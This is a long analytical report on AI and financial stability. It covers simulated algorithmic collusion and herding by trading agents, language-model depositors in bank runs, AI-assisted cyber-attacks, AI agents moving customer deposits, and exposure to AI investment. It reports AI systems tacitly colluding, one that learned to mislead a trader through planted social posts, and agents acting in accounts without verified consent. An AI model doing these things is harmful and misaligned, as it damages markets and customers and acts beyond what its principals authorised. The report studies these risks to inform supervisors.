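Reinforcement learning algorithms can coordinate even when they share no training text. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used such algorithms to simulate informed traders, who know more than others about an asset's value. A large order reveals what the trader knows and moves the price against the trader. Informed traders who compete trade heavily and lose much of their profit, so each earns more if they all trade less. The algorithms learned to trade less, although they had no way to communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

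Dou and colleagues identified two ways in which this happens. In the first, each trader holds back because the other would react to an unusual price by trading heavily. Suppose two traders earn $6 million a month each when both hold back and $4 million each when both trade heavily. If one trades heavily while the other holds back, it earns $9 million that month, $3 million more than usual. The other sees the unusual price and trades heavily for the next three months, which costs the first trader $2 million a month, or $6 million in all, leaving it $3 million worse off overall. According to Dou and colleagues, this mechanism works only when there is little random trading, which would disguise the cause of a price move, and when many investors largely ignore information.

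The other mechanism is a shared flaw in learning. Suppose a bold strategy earns more than a cautious one on average but sometimes makes a large loss. An algorithm that happens to lose early gives the bold strategy a low score and stops using it, so no later results can correct the score. Early good luck has a less lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps using the strategy and further results correct the score. Algorithms with the same flaw therefore all drift towards caution. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even in efficient markets, where the threat does not work.

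Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers deny any agreement or intent. The objection matters in court, and it fits the second mechanism especially well. But a financial authority would care about both mechanisms whether or not they legally count as collusion. Both make prices less informative and the market less liquid, so investors find it harder to trade without moving the price.

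Real markets might change before algorithms had time to learn such behaviour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied two simulated firms that set product prices with a newer kind of reinforcement learner. The algorithms could reach high, coordinated prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations they had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other firm. Those 50,000 periods would take 137 years at one price a day, but 14 hours at one a second. However, trading financial assets differs from setting shop prices, and the simulated firms faced steady demand.

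### Why the results clash

The experiments that found less herding and those that found coordination gave their traders different information and different goals.

| Experiment | What traders knew | What they aimed for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee, original instructions | Separate private signals and past trades | A good decision on each signal | No herding |
| Hansen and Lee, added guidance | The same | Maximum profit | Herding in 47% of decisions |
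| Ross and colleagues, no commentary | A similar estimate of value | Profitable trades | More accurate prices |
| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | The same estimate and shared false claims about it | Trades at the lower value in the comments | Errors five to seven times those of random traders |
| Saxena and colleagues, six different models | Past prices and the dividend | Accurate forecasts | Bubbles in about half of runs |
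| Dou and colleagues | Superior information about value | Profit, learned by trial and error | Traders hold back together |

None of these experiments puts reinforcement learners and language models in the same market with the same incentives, so they cannot show exactly how much of the conflict in the results comes from the type of system. But the language-model experiments show that the same type of system can behave differently under different conditions. Hansen and Lee kept the same models and changed only the guidance, Ross and colleagues changed only the commentary, and Saxena and colleagues turned a stable forecaster into a trend-follower by changing its neighbours.

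The type of system affects how coordination begins. Reinforcement learners need many rounds of feedback from one another, whereas language models with similar training may act alike on the first trade. The two types can also work together. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a reinforcement learner that controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The reinforcement learner learned to mislead a trader who followed public mood, and raised its profit by about 50%.

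Instructions may matter most for language models. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market and gave models different strategies, information and starting wealth. The models followed the strategies in their instructions. The market had bubbles and reacted slowly to news, and Lopez-Lira concluded that prompts could make traders act alike. In a simulation by Vidler and a colleague, the language model's slight bias against trading was enough to stop trading completely. A supervisor's register would therefore need to record the instructions and news feeds that a firm gives its model, as well as the model's name.

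### Simulated depositors

Other researchers use language models as substitutes for people. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, Sophia Kazinnik showed simulated bank customers a viral post urging people to withdraw their money, and tested messages that might calm them. The online appendix describes a matching survey of 1,200 Americans in March 2025. Respondents had to imagine that there was a run on another local bank and that some of their deposits at their own bank were uninsured. They were randomly divided into eight groups, most of which saw a further message, such as an email from the bank or a headline quoting the president.

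Kazinnik used these answers to correct the model's answers, then placed 600 simulated depositors in a network where each had about eight contacts and reacted to their withdrawals. Direct, personal messages from the bank substantially reduced depositors' intention to withdraw if the messages gave strong reassurance and said explicitly that the bank would survive.

The comparison with the 1,200 human respondents has three weaknesses. Only about 150 of them saw each message, so a difference of less than about 11 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. People who had not completed high school made up 25% of the simulated customers but only 1% of the human respondents, or about a dozen people. Finally, all the human respondents were reporting what they would do with imaginary money.

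In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) studied how panic spreads from one bank to another. They used language models to simulate depositors, who decided whether to withdraw and could write posts that others read. They modelled the network on Twitter activity during the US bank runs of March 2023 and tried 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points. Runs were more likely and faster when a bank's depositors were more closely connected, even when the bank's finances stayed the same. The risk that trouble would spread between banks rose sharply once the rate of information spillover between their depositors reached about 0.10.

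The model also reproduced the order of failures among Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a typical regional bank. This is a modest success, because three banks can fail in only six orders and the researchers used data from the crisis to set up the scenario. Rajan and Ruaño call their work a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast, so a supervisor should not treat 0.10 as a danger threshold.

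Both studies may also focus on the wrong depositors. Rajan and Ruaño cite research on payments data which found that a small number of large depositors drove the runs of March 2023. A company treasurer with $50 million at stake may react differently from a household, and neither study tested AI agents that manage cash for such a company.

### The Bank of England's simulations and its view of agents

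Central banks have begun to run their own experiments. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied to a parliamentary committee that had asked for AI stress tests. She wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was working with foreign authorities on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd and make a crisis worse (Breeden, 2026). The work could also explore building public policy goals into the agents' objectives as a remedy. Hansen and Lee's results suggest that new instructions can change how agents behave, but also that firms would resist instructions that discouraged herding, since the guided models had an expected payoff about four times that of the others.

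In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare language models with simple rule-based programs as managers of investment portfolios. The comparison could show whether language models add a new risk or just repeat what older trading software does. A BIS poster lists further aims, including finding what makes agents act alike and what amplifies their behaviour under stress. The partners plan to publish a report, but they had released no results by late November, when Business Quarter reported that the work was still under way.

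The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites recent incidents as evidence of the difficulty of "aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the stability of the UK financial system, considers cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to that stability as a result.

According to Business Quarter, the committee believes financial firms still make only limited use of agents in functions on which the whole system depends. It wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. It also warns that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. In the false-news experiment, for example, the models that damaged the market were following the information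 they had received.

A similar problem could arise in payments. SUERF's *From prompts to payments* describes an experiment in which an AI agent managed a bank's cash in a simulated payment system. The agent acted prudently, using cash sparingly and referring suspicious instructions to staff. But banks rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so payments could jam if every bank's agent saved cash by waiting for the others to pay first, a risk that testing one agent would not reveal.

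### From a simulated market to a real one

A government cannot use these experiments to measure its own risk. Ross and colleagues had to choose how far a given imbalance between buy and sell orders would move the price. Doubling that number doubles the immediate price change, and the experiment cannot show which number is right for Frankfurt or Mumbai. Their traders also had no lenders who could demand repayment, so the market could not produce the fire sales that make real crises severe. No simulation can show how much of a country's trading is controlled by AI agents.

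Agents may also behave differently when the losses are real. Hansen and Lee told their models that each unit of the game's currency was worth either nothing or £1 million, and the share of decisions that followed the private signal barely changed, from 97% to 95%. This suggests that high stakes alone do not make these models herd, but no model in the game could go bankrupt. Language models are imperfect substitutes for human investors. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a year of trading in shares of large US companies and found that the models' changes in trading style only partly matched theories of how people invest.

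The results would transfer better if supervisors tested the systems that local firms use, with the same instructions, news feeds and trading limits. The simulated market would need to match the country's real pattern of holdings and borrowing, and include human or rule-based traders who could buy when the agents sold. Supervisors would also need to test each new version of a model, since models from the same developer can behave very differently.

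Supervisors could then check the simulation against real trades. The standard herding measure, named after the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, takes the funds trading a stock and compares the share that are buying it with the share of purchases among all funds' trades. If half of all trades are purchases but 80% of the funds trading one company's shares are buying them, the excess is 30 percentage points, less an allowance for chance. Before firms switched to a new model, a supervisor could use the simulation to predict how much this excess would change, then compare the prediction with the firms' trading records after the switch. A simulation that predicted several such changes correctly, including some on days of sharp price falls, would deserve much more trust than one that had only reproduced a past crisis.

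## What cyber-attacks, outages and past runs show

AI has not yet caused a national financial crisis, so assessors have to learn from crises with other causes and from smaller events in which AI played some part.

### Three precedents

In the events below, a market, a bank and a widely used program each failed within hours or days. None of these failures involved the kind of AI that now worries regulators.

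| Event | Size | Speed | What stopped it | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | US shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value, and the Dow Jones index fell about 9% | Minutes, with most of the loss recovered within half an hour | A five-second pause in futures trading, after which buyers returned | Simple trading programs that followed fixed rules |
| Run on Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of all deposits | Less than 48 hours from bad news to closure | Regulators closed the bank, and the government protected all its depositors | None known |
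| CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | The faulty update was available for 78 minutes, but repairs took days | CrowdStrike withdrew the update, and customers' staff repaired many machines by hand | None in the fault, which was an ordinary software error |

The flash crash began when investors were already nervous and an investment company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts on US shares. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few traders wanted to keep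 the contracts. Each program followed its instructions, and the damage came from the way they interacted. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day, and researchers still disagree about how much he contributed, even though they have records of every trade.

Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and said it needed new capital. 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and many of its customers were technology companies that shared investors and talked to one another. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day, which would have brought the total to more than 80% of its deposits. By comparison, depositors withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days in 2008, according to the Federal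 Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday morning in March 2023. By Sunday evening the US government had promised to protect all its depositors, and the Federal Reserve had offered other banks loans against the face value of their bonds. Signature Bank also failed that weekend, and First Republic failed seven weeks later. The weekend gave officials time to work out a plan while branches and the main payment systems were closed. AI agents that move money at any hour could take that pause away.

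A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs deep inside customers' computers, reached less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. One insurance analytics firm estimated the direct loss to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The main payment systems kept running, so the outage did not become a financial crisis. The harm to a country depends more on what the failed machines do and how long they take to repair than on how many fail.

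### Mythos and the official response

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners because of the danger. The BIS bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos completed 68.6% of the expert-level hacking tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4% a few weeks later. Each model also took over an entire simulated company network in some attempts.

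The bulletin estimates that each attempt at a full attack would cost $5,000–10,000 on Mythos and as little as $50–100 on the cheapest models. If a cheap model costs $100 an attempt and succeeds once in 500 attempts, each success costs $50,000 on average, compared with $22,500 for a stronger model that costs $7,500 an attempt and succeeds once in three. The danger therefore grows as cheap models become more reliable, even if their price stays the same.

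Large US banks with early access to Mythos hurried to fix dozens of weaknesses it had found, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Governments and central banks responded within weeks. In mid-May, the UK finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told British firms to prepare. Their joint statement, quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), described the leading models as already better, faster and cheaper than a skilled human attacker. The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information.

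The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk in the EU from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (CMS, *ESRB*). On 7 July the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to 110 banks and gave them until the end of October to produce a plan (OODA Loop, *Top banking watchdogs issue stark warning over AI-driven cyber attacks*). Eurozone banks were shut out of the most capable models by restrictions at the time (Cyprus Mail, *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats*, 2026), so they had to plan for models they could not try on their own systems, while some US competitors were already using them to make repairs.

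The ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of them, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. A deficiency may be minor, so the first figure does not mean that attackers could break into 92% of banks. The scores are more worrying because they reflect a judgement about each bank's overall position. In the same month, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) described eurozone banks as well supplied with cash and capital. The two findings are compatible because capital absorbs losses but does not restore a failed payment system.

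The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in May that extreme losses from a cyber-attack could leave banks short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets, according to eNCA's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system*. The IMF expects attackers to look for regions with weak defences, which could expose poorer countries more than others. It also considers some breaches inevitable, so it wants countries to work on containing attacks and recovering from them as well as keeping intruders out.

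All this is evidence of what AI can do and how seriously officials take it, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. In July, Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that people seemed so far to have used these models mainly for good, to find and repair flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software.

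### How one flaw could halt payments at several banks

Bailey said that one flaw could affect the whole system through the suppliers, software components and infrastructure that banks share. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) also describes common exposures as a danger, along with the shrinking time defenders have to react.

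A hypothetical country has six large banks. On a normal day, each pays €2 billion to each of the other five, so it sends €10 billion and receives €10 billion. Each also keeps €5 billion of cash at the central bank. Four of the banks use the same program to prepare their payments, and criminals discover a flaw in it before the supplier does.

1. The criminals get into all four banks. One bank notices that its payment records have changed.
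2. The other three banks learn of this within an hour. They cannot tell whether their own records are correct, so they disconnect from the payment system. At this point, caution stops more payments than the criminals do.
3. The two unaffected banks keep paying. Each sends €8 billion to the four disconnected banks during the day and gets nothing back from them. The money reaches the accounts of the four banks at the central bank, but they cannot send it on.
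4. Each unaffected bank has only €5 billion of cash to cover an €8 billion drain. Once they see the problem, both delay their payments, and the stoppage spreads to banks that nobody attacked.
5. Employers cannot pay wages and shops cannot pay suppliers. Customers hear that several banks are in trouble, and some try to move their savings as soon as the systems return.

In this example, the damage would be much smaller if more banks used different programs. If two banks used the faulty one, each unaffected bank would lose €4 billion over the day, which its €5 billion could cover, but if three did, each would lose €6 billion and run short. A supervisor who knew which program each bank used could find that threshold before an attack.

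The central bank can also lend each unaffected bank the missing €3 billion so that it can keep making payments. The Federal Reserve did something similar after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when damage to communications left a large New York bank unable to send payments normally. On 12 September, the Federal Reserve lent banks more than $45 billion. Such loans deal with the fourth step, but they cannot repair the four banks' records.

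How long the stoppage lasts depends on whether the bank can trust those records. After the CrowdStrike outage, engineers knew what had gone wrong and could trust the data on the machines. After a break-in, a bank must also work out which payments are genuine, and an error could send money to criminals or pay wages twice. Bailey wrote that the Bank of England was considering two stronger safeguards for vital services: the ability to rebuild systems from scratch in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service in the meantime, perhaps enough for wages and food purchases.

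An attack on this scale is also hard to carry out. In July Bailey said that success in a simulation does not prove that a model can defeat a well-defended bank. He added that the best models struggled to work reliably and secretly in realistic conditions and were expensive to use at scale, and that access to the strongest was restricted. He warned against relying on any of these limits to last.

Payments could also stop without an attacker. If AI finds many more software flaws, banks and their suppliers will have to install many more urgent updates, and Bailey regards the resulting errors and outages as a possible systemic risk. If one urgent update in 5,000 caused a serious outage, a bank that installed 500 a year could expect such an outage once a decade, and one that installed 2,000 could expect it every two and a half years. The CrowdStrike outage shows how a supplier's mistake can reach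 thousands of organisations at once. Delaying updates leaves known flaws open for longer, so the answer is to test updates faster and release them gradually, starting with a few machines, where a bad update would do less damage.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that suppliers were by then fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

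Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers in the autumn were exploiting familiar weaknesses. They combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They did not need the ability to discover new flaws, for which Mythos became famous.

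AI's contribution was therefore speed, persistence and low cost. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter. The FBI reported that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of the tools, which was reportedly also used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. On 1 December the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

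The number of critical software flaws published worldwide has also risen, from an average of about seven a day in 2018–2021 to ten a day in 2022–2025 and almost 20 a day between the beginning of April and mid-May 2026, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. These increases do not necessarily mean that the danger has grown. A published flaw is one that somebody has found and that users can usually repair, so the count rises when defenders do well. Growth in the number of software companies and security researchers may also have raised the count.

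### The ECB's comparison of attackers and defenders

On 16 November, the ECB published a fuller analysis, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and three colleagues, 2026), which combined records of past attacks with test results and price comparisons for AI models. It concluded that AI could favour attackers, at least in the near term, as reported in EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Attackers can use cheap agents and ignore the rules, while banks need the most advanced models, must follow regulations on their use and take longer to reach decisions.

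A country that relies on restricted access to advanced AI models for protection may have only a few months to make repairs before widely available models can do some of the same tasks. Chinese models, many of which anyone can download and modify, matched Mythos on simpler security tests in about August, four months after its release in April. Eurozone banks were then still writing the plans due at the end of October. Only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests, so the most difficult attacks will probably remain rare for somewhat longer.

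The attack records are weaker evidence than the model tests. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which covers publicly reported attacks that have a political side or involve critical infrastructure. It leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, although these are among the most likely to hit a bank. The repository also broadened its inclusion rules in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks. Reporting delays make the latest months look quieter than they were.

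A researcher could correct for the change in rules by applying the old rules to every year. If the database held 100 attacks in one year and 180 in the next, but only 120 of the 180 met the old rules, the comparable rise would be 20% instead of 80%. This method cannot correct for the missing ransomware attacks, because the database does not contain them.

### AI agents and customers' deposits

Major banks have already found AI agents trying to act in retail accounts, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in Milan on 16 November 2026. The banks could not verify that the customers had authorised the agents or wanted what they were doing. Barr, who led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank, warned that agents could detect a difference in interest rates or a sign of financial strain and move deposits automatically, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).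 A run could then happen within minutes. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that his proposed safeguards include proof of consent for each specific action and technical limits on what an agent can do.

Barr's observation is direct evidence that agents are trying to use customers' accounts, but not that they have moved enough money to weaken a bank. Some of the agents may have been doing what their owners wanted, and others may have belonged to fraudsters. If a bank that cannot tell the two apart blocks all agents during a run, customers may think it is refusing to pay. If it admits them, it may lose deposits to thieves as well as to worried savers.

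Technical obstacles and the inertia of depositors make it doubtful that AI agents will soon cause a run among ordinary savers, according to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). Many households leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing, even when they could earn much more elsewhere. A household with $20,000 at 0.5%, for example, gives up $700 a year if another bank pays 4%. Most of their deposits are also insured, so they have less reason to run.

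This argument is weaker for companies. At Silicon Valley Bank, businesses with large uninsured balances had a strong reason to withdraw quickly, and a company treasurer is more likely than a household to give software permission to move cash. To judge the risk, a supervisor would need to know how much uninsured money AI agents can transfer without a person's approval. The number of households that use a shopping or budgeting assistant would be a poor measure of this.

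Agents could also weaken banks without any panic. If they moved savers' money whenever a better rate appeared, which savers tend not to do themselves, banks would have to pay more for deposits or replace them with less stable funding. A bank with $10 billion of deposits at 0.5% would pay an extra $350 million a year if it had to offer 4%. This would happen over months and could leave a weak bank with less profit to absorb losses in a shock.

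### Drawing conclusions from a short record

The lack of an AI-caused financial crisis so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because the most capable hacking models had existed for only about eight months by early December 2026. If the yearly chance of such a crisis in a country were 20%, the probability of eight months without one would be about 86%. Even at 50% a year, it would be 63%.

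Adding other countries' experience helps less than it seems to. If 30 countries had faced equal and independent risks, they would have a combined 20 years of experience, and 20 years without a crisis would make a yearly risk above 14% per country unlikely. But the countries use much of the same software and the same cloud companies, so their risks are not independent. One flaw could cause crises in many of them on the same day. The risk also changes as models improve, so the early months are a poor guide to the later ones.

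Alarming statistics need the same caution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It lists the ECB and ESRB warnings, although *ECB and ESRB Urge Banks to Prepare for AI-Enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) says that nobody had reported actual harm. The number of such entries can rise because officials are worried, even if attackers do nothing new. After an attack, investigators often cannot tell which tools the attackers used. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that attackers do not report themselves, so data on breaches show more about the type of incident than about AI's part in it.

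For each event, an assessor can ask what would probably have happened without AI. CrowdStrike's update would have failed in the same way. Many of the autumn attacks could still have happened, but more slowly and against fewer targets, since the NCSC found that the AI tools gave attackers no new capability. An attack through a flaw that only an advanced model could find might not have happened. There is no public record of such an attack stopping payments in any country.

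Near misses would add a great deal to this evidence, but banks have good reason to keep them quiet, because news of a narrow escape could frighten depositors or attract other attackers. Supervisors know about some of these cases but, as Bailey told parliament, cannot disclose much of what they learn about individual firms. If criminals tried the same flaw at ten banks that shared a supplier, and nine blocked them while one lost data, the public would see only one badly run bank. If all ten reported the attempt in confidence, the supervisor could identify the shared supplier and ask what would have happened if the other nine had been slower to block the attack.

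## What market and lending data show about dependence on AI investment

A country has far more evidence about its exposure to the AI investment boom than about its exposure to AI-enabled attacks, because share and bond prices are public, while banks keep quiet about attacks they narrowly survive. But prices reflect what investors expect and don't show who will lose money if those expectations are wrong.

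### How a country without AI companies is exposed

Dependence on AI investment is easiest to see in shareholdings. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* puts the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at about half the value of the world's listed shares. AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, compared with a quarter in 2022. A fund that tracks world markets therefore has about a quarter of its money in US AI companies. A pension fund with 40% of its assets in such a fund would lose about 5% of its total assets if AI share prices halved.

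These proportions are rough. The Bank identified AI companies from the holdings of AI-focused investment funds and counted each company's full market value. This overstates the exposure, because a company like Microsoft would still sell office software after an AI crash. However, the method may miss builders and equipment makers that depend on data centres.

| Link to AI | Effect of a fall in AI valuations | What an assessor needs to know |
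|---|---|---|
| Household savings | Savers feel poorer and spend less | How much of household wealth is in shares, including through funds |
| Pension funds and insurers | Pensions shrink, or employers and insurers cover the loss | Their AI shares, bonds and private loans |
| Bonds | Prices fall, and weaker borrowers may default | Who owns each bond |
| Bank loans | Banks lose money on data centres, or on funds that lent to them | Loans to AI companies and to private credit funds |
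| Private credit | Funds limit withdrawals and make fewer new loans | How many local firms borrow from the funds, and who invests in them |
| Exports and construction | Orders for chips, equipment and buildings dry up | The share of exports and building work that serves data centres |
| Government debt | Investors expect slower growth and demand higher interest | How much debt falls due soon |

A fall in AI valuations may harm the economy more through credit than through share prices. When Bank of England staff modelled such a fall, higher borrowing costs accounted for about half of the damage to UK output and lower share prices for just over a third.

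The AI boom can also raise a country's borrowing costs while it lasts. AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, according to the Bank of England's November report. If so, it makes mortgages and public debt more expensive even in countries that own no AI shares.

### The November 2026 figures

Until 2025, AI companies could pay for their data centres largely from their own cash. They then needed more than they earned and began to borrow. Morningstar reported that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue at least $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Including chipmakers and data-centre operators would bring the 2026 total above the UK government's own bond borrowing.

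The $305 billion is about 8% of all bonds that companies with good credit ratings will issue worldwide this year. According to the Bank's July report, hyperscalers accounted for over 15% of new US dollar bonds of this quality by early May, but only 3% of those outstanding at the end of 2025. Investors' holdings of hyperscaler bonds were therefore still small when the year began, but they are growing quickly.

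The definition of a hyperscaler also changed. The July report counted five companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The November list also includes SpaceX, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). Unless SpaceX is removed before the two reports are compared, part of the apparent growth may come from the longer list.

The Bank estimates these companies' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including bonds and other debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stresses that this measures obligations, not losses. For example, a company that has promised to buy $10 billion of chips will receive the chips, and a company that guarantees someone else's rent may never have to pay it.

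AI's share of borrowing has grown faster in riskier debt markets. Excluding refinancing, AI companies accounted for 41% of new US high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, they made up only 1% of a leading index of such bonds. The OECD estimates that 34% of private credit went into AI in 2025, up from 9% a year earlier.

The ECB concluded in November that eurozone banks would lose little directly if AI assets fell in value, though they could still suffer through their close links with investment funds, insurers and other non-banks. Eurozone investors are also directly exposed because AI companies now borrow in euros, as Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) explains. In May the ECB had also pointed to Europe's exposure to the North American private credit firms that help to fund AI, according to Ara's *The ECB warns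 of the AI bubble* (2026).

### Following the money through one data centre

The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, a developer might build a $10 billion data centre, where the building and its power supply cost $4 billion and the chips cost $6 billion. The developer would set up a separate company, known as a special-purpose vehicle, to own the site.

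1. An infrastructure fund puts $2 billion into the vehicle. Insurers and private credit funds lend it the other $8 billion at 8% over ten years, so it has to pay them about $1.2 billion a year.
2. An AI company agrees to rent the site for ten years at $1.5 billion a year. The company makes a loss, so the lenders insist that a hyperscaler guarantee the rent.
3. The vehicle buys the chips, and the chipmaker reports $6 billion of sales.
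4. The AI company earns only $900 million a year from the customers it serves from this site. The chipmaker invests $1.8 billion in the AI company, enough to cover the shortfall for three years.

The deal is circular because the chipmaker's investment helps to pay for the chips it sold. An analyst who looked at chip sales and data-centre rents would see strong demand, but final customers are paying only 60% of the rent. The ECB criticises circular financing in general for hiding the real level of customer demand.

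The arrangement can still work. If the AI company's sales grow by 20% a year, they exceed the rent in the fourth year, and about a third of the chipmaker's money is left over. If sales stay flat, that money runs out after three years, when the vehicle still owes $6.2 billion. If the building and used chips then sold for $4 billion, the infrastructure fund would lose its $2 billion and the lenders $2.2 billion without the guarantee. With the guarantee, the hyperscaler has to pay $10.5 billion of rent over the next seven years, although it never borrowed anything for the site.

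Bad news about AI would also hurt several of these companies at once. The chipmaker's share price would fall, and it would have less reason to invest in the AI company. The AI company would then need the guarantee just as the hyperscaler's own AI revenue fell short of expectations. Faisal notes that Nvidia's support for companies that depend on its chips has led to talk of a "Bank of Nvidia".

The length of the loan adds a further risk, because the chips may lose their value before the debt is repaid. In the example, the vehicle would still owe $4.8 billion after five years. If the chips were worthless by then, only the building would secure the debt. The Bank's July report found that most long-term AI debt had so far financed buildings and facilities, which last longer than chips, although a building that cannot house newer chips also loses value. JP Morgan expects chip purchases to require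 more than $2 trillion of funding over five years. Nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful, since shortages keep old chips in demand while rapid innovation makes them obsolete.

### What the autumn share falls broke

The Nasdaq Composite, a US index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). Morningstar reported that companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week later that month, then recovered part of it. The index fell again on 4 December, to slightly below its 5 November level, according to figures in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (Xinhua, December 2026).

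Borrowed money made the swings larger. Hedge funds, which by July had already borrowed about 40% more from their brokers than a year earlier, sold shares to reduce their debts. Some funds for ordinary investors also borrow, and promise to keep their shareholdings at a fixed multiple of their investors' money, so they have to sell on any day when prices fall.

Weaker AI borrowers also came under strain. Faisal reports that some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out data-centre capacity, traded at about 74 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would earn around 18% a year if CoreWeave repaid in full, which suggests that investors see a real chance of default. Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly trying to pass some of their AI loans to other investors. This would make the banks safer, but it may move the risk to investors whom bank supervisors do not oversee.

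The Bank of England found little spillover to other markets, and trading in UK government bonds worked well. Large borrowers could still raise money. SpaceX, for example, agreed a $32 billion debt deal in the same week that Nasdaq companies lost $4 trillion in market value.

However, this was a mild test compared with the bursting of the dotcom bubble in 2000, after which the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value. Leases and guarantees are also tested only when tenants stop paying, which may be years after share prices fall. The Bank warned that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also sell government bonds.

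### Lenders who lose if AI succeeds

A country can also lose money because AI works well. Early in 2026, new AI models led investors to doubt whether software companies could keep charging for products that AI might replace. The resulting sell-off affected lenders as well as shareholders, as prices fell for loans to software companies and for shares in some private credit funds.

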